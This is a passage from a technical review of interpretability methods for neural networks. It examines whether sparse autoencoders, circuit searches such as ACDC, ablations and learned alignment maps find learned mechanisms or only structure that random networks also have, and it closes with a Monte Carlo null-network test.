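| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

When a language model wrote and tested descriptions of the latents, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. About 30 percent of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7.

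Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline figures take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing accuracy in 21 and better causal editing in 20. Still, the frozen decoder achieved 87 percent of the fully trained SAE's gain over guessing in probing, so most of that gain doesn't require learned dictionary directions.

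The causal editing scores need a different reference point, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Each score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, and such an edit would fail completely at the first and succeed at the second. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore weak, while the soft-frozen version's 0.728 is as good as full training. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly have distinguished good SAEs from bad ones there.

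Selection also helps the baselines, as it does in supermasks. The probing test uses labels to pick the best of 73,728 latents, and the editing test trains a binary mask that selects which latents to swap. A random direction in a trained model's activations can carry information about a topic, and with so many to choose from, some will predict it well.

The soft-frozen version is the most successful baseline but also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine of 0.8 or more with any given feature. However, requiring each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point still leaves room for substantial learning. The direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions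 typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of up to about 0.31 with such a feature, explained variance fell to 0.691 and causal editing to 0.681, while probing accuracy only fell to 0.637.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, where the correct features are known. They generated 100-component vectors from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real text. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67 percent of the variance.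 An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well with mostly wrong directions. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one.

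## Ablation and circuit search applied to randomized models

A circuit search looks for a small set of connections that reproduces a behavior. Like mask training in supermasks, it optimizes a score, so it could return a convincing circuit from a network that never learned the behavior. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested three search methods on a network with scrambled weights, and they mostly did not find one. Another problem is that many different circuits can get the same score in a network that did learn the behavior.

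### How ACDC removes edges

The paper's main method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole network and deletes connections. It requires prompts that bring out the behavior and matching corrupted prompts that lack the information the behavior depends on. For the name task, the corrupted prompts mention three different names, so neither of the first two is the right answer. To delete a connection, ACDC replaces the value the receiving component gets from the sender with the sender's value on the corrupted prompt. The other components that read from the same sender still receive its normal value.

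The score is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full network's and is 0 when they are identical. ACDC works backward from the output and tries each component's incoming edges in turn. If deleting an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays deleted. With τ set to 0.05, four steps might go like this:

| Edge | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Change | Decision |
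|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | +0.40 | Keep |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | +0.02 | Delete |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | +0.04 | Delete |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.03 | Delete |

ACDC compares each deletion with the current circuit, so small losses can add up over many deletions. The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tries the edges, as it did on one of the paper's tasks.

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the name task, it kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit. With a much lower threshold, it kept 443 edges, some from heads that the manual study had not reported. Including these heads may be an error, or the manual circuit may be incomplete.

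The paper compared ACDC with two older pruning methods. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with an objective that favors low divergence and a small circuit. Head importance scoring (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much setting each component to its corrupted value would change the output, and keeps the components with the highest estimates.

### The reset-network test

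The paper built a reset network by permuting each layer's query, key and value matrices along the head dimension and also permuting the biases of any MLP blocks. These permutations destroy the learned function but preserve simple statistics such as the average size of the activations in each layer.

The main test used a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each, no MLP blocks and 305 edges. The task was induction, or continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should predict "ley". Each method searched the reset network for a circuit whose predictions matched those of the original trained network.

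When the target is the trained network's output, a close match would mean that the search had assembled something like induction from the reset network's scrambled components. Matching the reset network's own output would be uninformative, because that output is useless.

All three methods reached a much lower divergence on the trained network than on the reset one, so their scores depended on what the network had learned. However, HISP and SP also lowered the divergence on the reset network when deleted components were set to zero, and SP did so to some extent when they were replaced with corrupted values. The paper concludes that these two methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

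Part of this result may come from removing noise, which would make it less worrying. The reset left the token embeddings and the final matrix intact, and these can predict a likely next token from the current token alone. The scrambled heads add noise to that prediction. Setting a head to zero removes its noise, while giving it a corrupted value only replaces one noisy output with another. A search could therefore lower the divergence without building any induction mechanism. Scoring the reset network with every head deleted would show how much of the improvement comes from removing noise.

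The methods also had far fewer options to choose from in this test than a supermask search has. Good results here are reassuring for searches over heads and edges in small models, but they provide little evidence about searches over individual weights.

### Two pathways to the same output

Even in a network that performs the task, several of the circuits a search considers may look correct. A simple example is the overdetermined "or" network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, in which nodes A and B each copy a binary input X and the output, A OR B, should equal X. We can test each possible circuit by keeping its nodes and replacing the values of the other nodes with zero or with the values they take when X is flipped.

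| Nodes kept | Right answers, others set to 0 | Right answers, others given their value on the other input |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| A and B | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Neither | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

With zero ablation, the first three circuits tie, and preferring the smallest would leave out a node that the network uses.

Ablating either node alone in the full network also fails to show whether it matters, because the other node keeps the output correct. Ablating both does break the output, but searching for such pairs quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges form more than 500 million pairs, and a behavior could have three or more redundant pathways.

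The useful intervention is to turn on a pathway that should be off. If X is 0, setting either node to 1 flips the output, so each node can control the output by itself, and a circuit that omits either one is incomplete. The last column of the table shows the same effect when X is 0 and only A is kept, because B takes the value 1 and produces a wrong answer.

In a language model, the equivalent is to run a corrupted prompt and insert one component's value from the normal prompt. Standard circuit tests usually run the normal prompt instead and insert values from prompts without the clue, which resembles setting the other nodes to 0.

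The ACDC paper tests redundant heads with a one-layer transformer. Two heads each output 1, and the MLP block computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) from their outputs a and b. With both heads active, the result is 1 − ReLU(−1), or 1. Deleting one head gives 1 − ReLU(0), which is still 1, so ACDC removes the edge from whichever head it tries first. Deleting the other head as well would give 0, so ACDC keeps the second head's edge. HISP found neither head, because ReLU is flat at −1 and both gradients are zero. SP found one head and several unnecessary components.

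One of the two pathways may not be a product of training. Suppose A is a head that learned to copy X, and B is a skip connection or random layer that happens to carry X. If the later layers can read both, ablating A will have no effect, and the researcher may conclude that the learned head does nothing. Random structure that survives training can therefore cause researchers to miss a real mechanism, as well as to infer one that isn't there.

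### Counting every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit, to find out how common such ties are. Their first example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network's 18 connections have 262,144 possible subsets, and 85 of the resulting circuits computed XOR perfectly when run alone.

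Each circuit also had many interpretations. Méloux and colleagues described every unit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into low and high groups. If a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1, dividing at 0.2 makes it an OR gate and dividing at 0.6 makes it an AND gate. They accepted an interpretation if the gates fitted together consistently from input to output. The 85 circuits had 45,543 accepted interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

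As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts because the larger comparison only included circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network.

Some of this abundance comes from the simplicity of the task, since an XOR circuit has to be right on only four inputs. Circuits also count as different if they differ by a single connection. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of gates a network was trained to compute from one to four, the number of interpretations per gate fell. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

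A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the full network contains at least 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues mention that they also found multiple explanations in randomly initialized networks that happened to compute a logic gate, but they don't say how many. Unlike the networks in other false discoveries in interpretability, these random networks really do perform the task. Two binary inputs allow only 16 possible functions, so some random networks will compute a given gate by chance. A circuit found in one of them may correctly describe how it works, but it can't be evidence of learning. Having many equally good circuits also isn't a sign that a network is untrained, since trained networks have them too.

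### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same ambiguity in GPT-2, a real language model. They searched for a set of edges that could perform the name task with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
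| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy with only these edges | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only the other edges | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sets share 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of all the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, despite the penalty, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. It is still very small for two explanations of the same behavior. As the number of sets grew to 20, the number of edges common to all of them fell steadily.

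Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits coexist in the model's normal operation, unlike backup heads, which become active only after an ablation. The last row of the table makes this hard to accept, because removing Set 1 leaves 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in Set 2, yet accuracy falls to about chance. In the "or" network, by contrast, removing A leaves B working. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are crucial, or perhaps Set 2 works only when most of the model is ablated. Either way, the result doesn't show that the intact model runs two independent mechanisms at once.

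The search itself may account for part of the result. Choosing 1,158 edges out of about 32,500 can encode roughly 7,200 bits of information, so the selection could improve substantially on what the model does. The objective also rewarded sets whose removal destroys performance, so the low accuracies in the last row partly result from optimization. Running the same search on a reset network would help to distinguish computation already present in the model from computation created by selecting edges.

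In the most extreme result, only three edges are enough to perform the name task. No single edge is essential, since the search could find good alternatives after any of the three was removed. Such small circuits may work partly because the scoring rule only requires the right name to be more probable than the wrong one, which appears twice in the prompt. A circuit could therefore succeed by making repeated names less likely, without any mechanism for copying the right one.

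### How the type of ablation changes the circuit

A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. In the original study of the name task, the 26-head circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other settings:

- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score. When the test also distinguished between token positions, the median was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
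- Replacing values with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating at every token position also lowered the score.

The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2/2.05, or 98 percent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 1,000 percent, which average 538. Miller and colleagues found much higher scores with the per-prompt calculation, and some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore score near 100 percent on average while matching the model poorly on many prompts.

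The type of ablation can also determine which edges belong to the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr models, small transformers whose weights are compiled from a known program instead of trained. One such model computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The attention head that does this uses one edge only to get the tokens' positions. This position information is the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. The edge seems essential if its value is set to zero instead, because that destroys the position information.

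The ACDC paper scored its search methods against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although the searches used values from other prompts. After Miller and colleagues corrected this mismatch, all three methods recovered the Tracr circuits perfectly.

Resample ablation leaves in place any structure that is the same for every prompt, whether it comes from training or the architecture. A circuit can rely on these constant parts without including them, so a claim that the circuit is sufficient means that it is sufficient when those parts are present.

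Ablation can also make a circuit found by search look better than one researchers worked out by hand. Li and Janson measured the loss caused by ablating everything outside a name-task circuit. With the usual replacement values, searched circuits with fewer edges than the manual circuit had 84 to 85 percent less loss. With the constants that do the least damage, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less loss than the manual one. Much of the apparent advantage of searched circuits therefore seems to come from choosing edges that avoid disturbing the model. The least damaging constants have to be trained, so a comparison with a random network should train them on that network too.

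### Known circuits compared with random edge sets

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies three strict statistical tests to six published circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are related to the full model's. The minimality test looks for circuit edges that matter no more than edges on a randomly added path. Two of the circuits came from Tracr models. Another, the docstring circuit, predicts variable names in Python documentation.

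| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test found no violation in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one. The failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the later-year circuit, and about 20 percent in the name circuit, without reducing faithfulness.

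The same circuits did well against random circuits. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits of a given size and tested whether each published circuit was more faithful than at least 90 percent of them. The name and later-year circuits passed this test even when the random circuits contained 90 percent of the model's edges. In the versions the ACDC paper reconstructed, the name circuit has 1,041 edges and the later-year circuit has 262, so they beat random circuits about 28 and 113 times their size. The induction and docstring circuits, which come from smaller models, beat random circuits with 30 percent of the edges.

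A random set that contains 90 percent of the edges will usually miss about a tenth of the real circuit, which is evidently enough to seriously damage performance. This is strong evidence that the published circuits contain edges the model depends on. It doesn't show that they are the only good choice, because a random set is a weak baseline for a set found by search. Chen and colleagues' sets also differ greatly from random draws and from each other.

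Removing the circuits gave less consistent results. For all four circuits found in trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed this test when the random sets could include edges from the circuit itself. On the name and later-year tasks, replacing the circuit's values with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing every value in the model. This would make sense if mixing information from two prompts is harmful, because a fully replaced model processes only the corrupted prompt. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

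### Five claims about circuits

An untrained network ranks the two names in the name task no better than chance, so no ablation can make it much worse. If ablating a part takes a trained model from 99 percent accuracy to 50 percent, random structure can't account for the original 99 percent. A large drop is therefore good evidence that the part is necessary. It is also harder to explain away than a high faithfulness score, which a search can produce by selecting the right combination of parts.

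The drop has to be specific, though, meaning larger than the drop from ablating similar parts and larger than the drop on unrelated tasks. These comparisons matter because Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit sometimes hurt performance barely more than ablating another task's circuit. The drop should also persist when the replacement value is less disruptive, and the search that found the part shouldn't have optimized for the drop. Even then, the part may not have learned anything, because the re-initialization experiments found that trained networks can come to depend on layers that still have their initial random weights.

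Random structure is a greater problem for claims that a circuit is sufficient. Supermasks are sufficient circuits in untrained networks, and they also work on new examples. The risk is lower when a method chooses among heads or edges and tries to match the full model's output. The reset-network test suggests that ACDC is fairly safe in small models. With any method, the evidence for sufficiency is the difference between the search's score on the trained network and its score on a reset or random one.

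Researchers often support the claim that a behavior is located in one part of a network by corrupting the input and then restoring that part's normal activations. If the right answer returns, they conclude that the part computes it. But a random layer may pass on most of its input, so restoring all of its activations would give later layers the information that the corruption removed. The right answer could then return even if the layer only carries that information and the computation happens elsewhere.

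Restoration results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Li and Janson studied how GPT-2-XL recalls facts about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. They hid the subject, either by adding noise to its embeddings or by replacing them with a trained constant, and then restored five neighboring attention layers at a time at the last token. With noise, the best group recovered 20.2 percent of the lost probability, and groups centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0 percent on average. With the constant, the figures were 42.6 and 1.7 percent. Recovery in the same model was therefore diffuse with noise and concentrated with the constant. A claim that a particular part of a model performs a computation needs evidence from more than one kind of corruption, and a test of whether a random version of that part would restore the answer equally well.

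Ablation alone gives its weakest support to the claim that a part does nothing, because behavior would also stay the same if a skip connection, a backup head or a random layer carried the same signal. Removing many parts together is a better test than removing them one at a time. Shi and colleagues removed half of the later-year circuit together, but they had already ablated everything outside the circuit, so the edges they removed may still matter in the intact model. Activating a part when it should be inactive can reveal an influence that ablation misses.

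The last claim, that *this is the only circuit*, is doubtful even without random structure. Small trained networks contain dozens or thousands of perfect circuits, and GPT-2 contains at least two nearly separate sets of edges that perform the name task perfectly. Random structure can add alternatives by carrying the same information along several routes. A high faithfulness score can't support a claim of uniqueness, because it measures only the circuit that the search returned. Better evidence would be a search that penalizes overlap with the known circuit and fails to find another, together with interventions that turn on possible alternative pathways and leave the output unchanged.

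## Interchange interventions with learned alignments on random models

Some researchers go beyond finding a circuit and claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They test this by learning a transformation of the activations to find the algorithm's variables, which gives them much more freedom than choosing edges. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used flexible transformations to match untrained language models perfectly to an algorithm for the name task, which those models cannot perform.

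### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. It requires that changing a variable in the algorithm have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the system. Producing the same outputs on ordinary inputs is not enough, because different algorithms can compute the same function.

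A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, the answer is "true" for AABB and ABCD but "false" for ABCC. One candidate algorithm first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

An interchange intervention tests this algorithm with two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is ABCC and the source is DDEF:

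| Run of the algorithm | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ABCC | No | Yes | False |
| Source, DDEF | Yes | No | False |
| Base, with the left result from the source | Yes | Yes | True |

The experimenter then makes the same swap in the network, replacing the base run's activations that supposedly hold the left result with those from the source run. If the network now outputs "true", it agrees with the algorithm. Both original outputs were "false", so repeating either one would not count as agreement. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. On this task, guessing gives an IIA of 50 percent.

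### How distributed alignment search works

The network may not store a variable in whole units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the base (0, 1), the units are −0.34 and 0.94. For the source (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying x₁ from the source should change the answer to "true", but copying h₁ gives a sum of only 1.54. The swap fails because each unit mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair of activations by 20 degrees separates x₁ from x₂. If we swap the first rotated value and rotate back, the units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true".

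Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent while the network stays frozen. For each base and source, it rotates the activations, swaps a chosen number of the rotated values, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's. DAS therefore optimizes for correct answers, as edge-popup does when it builds a classifier from random weights.

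In a trained network with three layers of 16 units, DAS reached an IIA of 100 percent in the first layer for the algorithm that checks both pairs. Matches that used whole units scored lower, with 60 percent for the best one from a brute-force search and 73 percent for the one closest to the learned rotation. For an algorithm that only stores the first object, DAS scored at most 53 percent. These scores come from the same data that trained the rotations.

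### Early tests on random models

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on frozen random networks that performed the task at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA increased when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS searches through existing random mechanisms and cannot construct entirely new behaviors. This is limited reassurance, because a supermask also consists entirely of weights that existed before the search.

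*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared interpretability methods on linguistic tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. DAS changed the models' behavior most effectively. Sutter and colleagues cite this study and the one by Geiger and colleagues as cases where such methods sometimes scored above chance on random models.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used a different baseline. They kept the trained model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, and replaced the learned rotation with a random one. Alpaca's task was to say whether a price fell between two limits, and it was correct 85 percent of the time. For two algorithms that check the price against the limits, learned rotations scored at least 85 percent and random rotations scored about 50 percent. For two other algorithms, learned rotations peaked at about 72 percent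 and random ones scored about 60 percent.

The random rotation tests an untrained map on a trained model, so it doesn't show how well a trained map could do on an untrained model. This limitation matters here because training can adjust the rotation matrix's 16.8 million entries.

### Non-linear maps on random models

An alignment map has to be invertible so that the experimenter can turn the swapped values back into activations, but causal abstraction doesn't require it to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with exactly invertible non-linear networks called RevNets, whose size they varied.

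They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. In trained networks, rotations did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, as Geiger and colleagues had found. RevNets scored close to 100 percent in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. On random networks, the most complex RevNet reached over 80 percent in the first layer in the best of five runs.

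The name task experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is Juana. Replacing the variable's value with the value from an ABAB sentence should change the answer to Kristi. Only these two names are possible answers in the scoring, so guessing gives 50 percent.

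RevNets reached 100 percent on random models of every size. Only the two larger models learned the task during training, and the trained versions of the two smaller ones scored lower than their random versions. The results for the largest model show how much the map's complexity matters:

| Alignment map | When it came close to 100 percent IIA |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | At every stage, including before training |
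| RevNet, 4 layers | At most stages, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Later in training |
| Rotation | Only in the fully trained model |

The model itself began to perform the task at about step 3,000. In a repeat with five other training seeds, RevNets gave perfect alignments in most cases. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure on one seed to poor training of the map.

For the random 31-million-parameter model, the map's error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps, then suddenly dropped. This suggests that the map itself may have been learning to solve the task.

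### The theorem and what it leaves out

Sutter and colleagues also proved that a perfect alignment map exists between any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions. Perfect here means correct on every swap that uses values produced by real inputs. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The network is injective in every layer, as random transformers almost surely are.
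- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that makes the later layers give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The last assumption excludes untrained networks that fail the task, so only the experiments support the claim about them. A small example shows why the theorem requires this assumption and how a random network can score well without satisfying it.

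Suppose the only inputs are AABB, AABC, ABCC and ABCD, numbered 1 to 4. An untrained network has different activations for each input but outputs "true" for all of them, so it gets two right. The alignment map identifies the input from the activations and writes its number in two places. Copying the first place from the source to the base leaves the source's number in the first place and the base's number in the second. The inverse map can then look up the algorithm's answer for that pair of numbers and return activations that make the network output that answer.

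| Source | Base | Numbers after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABC | ABCC | 2, 3 | True | True |
| ABCD | ABCC | 4, 3 | False | False |
| ABCC | ABCC | 3, 3 | False | True |

In the last row, the source and the base are the same, so the swap changes nothing. An invertible map must then return the original activations, and the network gives its usual wrong answer. Across all 16 combinations, the network is right on the 12 swaps between different inputs and on two of the other four, for an IIA of 87.5 percent. With a million inputs, a random pair would almost never contain the same input twice, so IIA would be close to 100 percent.

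The map does all the comparing of objects. The network only needs to keep the inputs distinct and have some activations that produce each answer. The proof uses a similar construction, in which every transformed value identifies the network's whole state.

A map that exists in theory may still be impossible to learn. For the algorithm that stores the first object, RevNet maps stayed near 50 percent accuracy even on trained networks. A RevNet could fit over 99 percent of 1,000 training swaps, but no more than 55 percent of 1.28 million. In practice, a map of limited size cannot match a network to every algorithm.

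### Testing on new inputs

A map that works as a lookup table should fail on inputs that were not in its training data. In the main name-task experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with separate sets of names for training and testing. They could no longer find an alignment for the random model, even with complex maps. The trained model still scored 100 percent with a RevNet and fairly high with a rotation.

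This is good evidence that the map for the random model depended on names it had already seen. Testing on new inputs detects memorization, but it can miss a map that has learned to perform the task. The objects in the hierarchical equality task are randomly drawn vectors, so the test swaps already contained new objects. Random networks still scored over 80 percent, presumably because the map had learned a general way to compare vectors.

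### Restricting the map

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which are much less able to do the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to evaluate "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", and each form gives a different algorithm. They trained one network to store the first form's intermediate results in particular units, and another to store the second form's.

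| Network trained to use | Rotation, correct algorithm | Rotation, other algorithm | RevNet, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | 100% | about 75% | close to 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | 100% | about 65% | 100% |

Rotations identified the correct algorithm and RevNets did not, but this was an easy case for rotations because training had placed each variable in its own units. Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that some models store information non-linearly, and a rotation could miss it. On the name task, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even rotations may learn part of a task.

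Some papers still use linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses a low-rank orthogonal map, which picks out a few directions in the activations, to search for variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible linear map and scores it on new swaps.

Arora and colleagues measured how much a map can memorize by adapting the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed for probes. Sutter and colleagues see the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy in probing and learned alignment, and note that research on probes never settled how to balance the two.

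### Spurious features found by linear maps

The follow-up *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linearity is not a complete safeguard. A linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a model's activations. One separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output when an experimenter moves the activations along it.

Suppose a model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". It also stores a value n, and the next verb is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, with n = −0.5, and the later layers don't use g. A linear map transforms the activations into s = g + n and d = g − n. For "man", s is −1.5 and d is −0.5. For "woman", s is 0.5. If we copy s from "woman" into "man" and transform back, n becomes (s − d)/2 = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and the model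 predicts a plural verb. The swap makes it falsely seem that gender controls the verb's number.

The paper proves that such a map exists whenever the two directions are available and the inputs cluster tightly enough along the first. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, the researchers found a map that made the subject's gender control the verb's number.

The second case is more worrying because the feature was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, removing the carry in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions succeeded. Within those two dimensions, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the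 answer. For a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the two directions could be aligned.

Removing the two dimensions from Llama lowered its accuracy only to 98.8 percent, so the model barely needed them for addition. The paper notes that other components might have compensated. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that, in causal abstraction generally, agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable.

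The parasite-feature experiments used only trained models, but the theorem behind them doesn't require training, so a random network with two suitable directions would have the same problem. Random layers often preserve directions that separate inputs. Whether they also have a direction that can be used to change the output probably depends on their width, since rotations didn't help on the small random networks that Geiger and colleagues tested but did help on very wide ones.

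## Which controls separate learned mechanisms from surviving structure

Researchers can use several kinds of null model to check whether a finding reflects something a network learned. Each kind removes different properties of the trained network, so each tests the finding against a different alternative explanation.

### The dead salmon scan

Brain imaging has a well-known example of running a method where it should find nothing. For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one for a change in signal while the photographs are shown. At a significance threshold of 0.001, it found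 an active region of 81 cubic millimeters in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about statistical corrections.

A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so a threshold of 0.001 lets about 130 pass by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even after they loosened the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 percent. Every major software package offered such corrections, but only 347 (71 percent) of the 490 brain-imaging studies they counted in five journals from 2008 had used one.

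Random networks pose a harder problem than the dead salmon that appeared to show brain activity in an fMRI scan. The salmon's apparent activity was noise, so correcting for multiple comparisons removed it. A random network does carry information about its input, so collecting more data only makes an above-chance result more certain. The remedy is to compare results with what random networks achieve instead of with chance.

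### A Monte Carlo test against null networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose turning this comparison into a standard statistical test. The researcher first chooses a family of null networks, such as fresh random draws of the same architecture. The next step is to run the interpretability method on the trained network and on B networks from the null family, recording a score such as probe accuracy or faithfulness each time. The p-value is

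p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were no different from the null networks, its score would be equally likely to have any of the B + 1 ranks. It would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is why the formula adds 1 to both the numerator and denominator.

| Null scores at least as high as the observed one | p with B = 20 | p with B = 100 |
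|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 1/101 = 0.010 |
| 1 | 2/21 = 0.095 | 2/101 = 0.020 |
| 4 | 5/21 = 0.238 | 5/101 = 0.0495 |
| 5 | 6/21 = 0.286 | 6/101 = 0.059 |

With 20 null networks and the usual threshold of 0.05, the trained network has to beat all of them. With 100, it can lose to up to four. The test is valid for any number of null networks, but using more allows smaller p-values and makes a real difference easier to detect.

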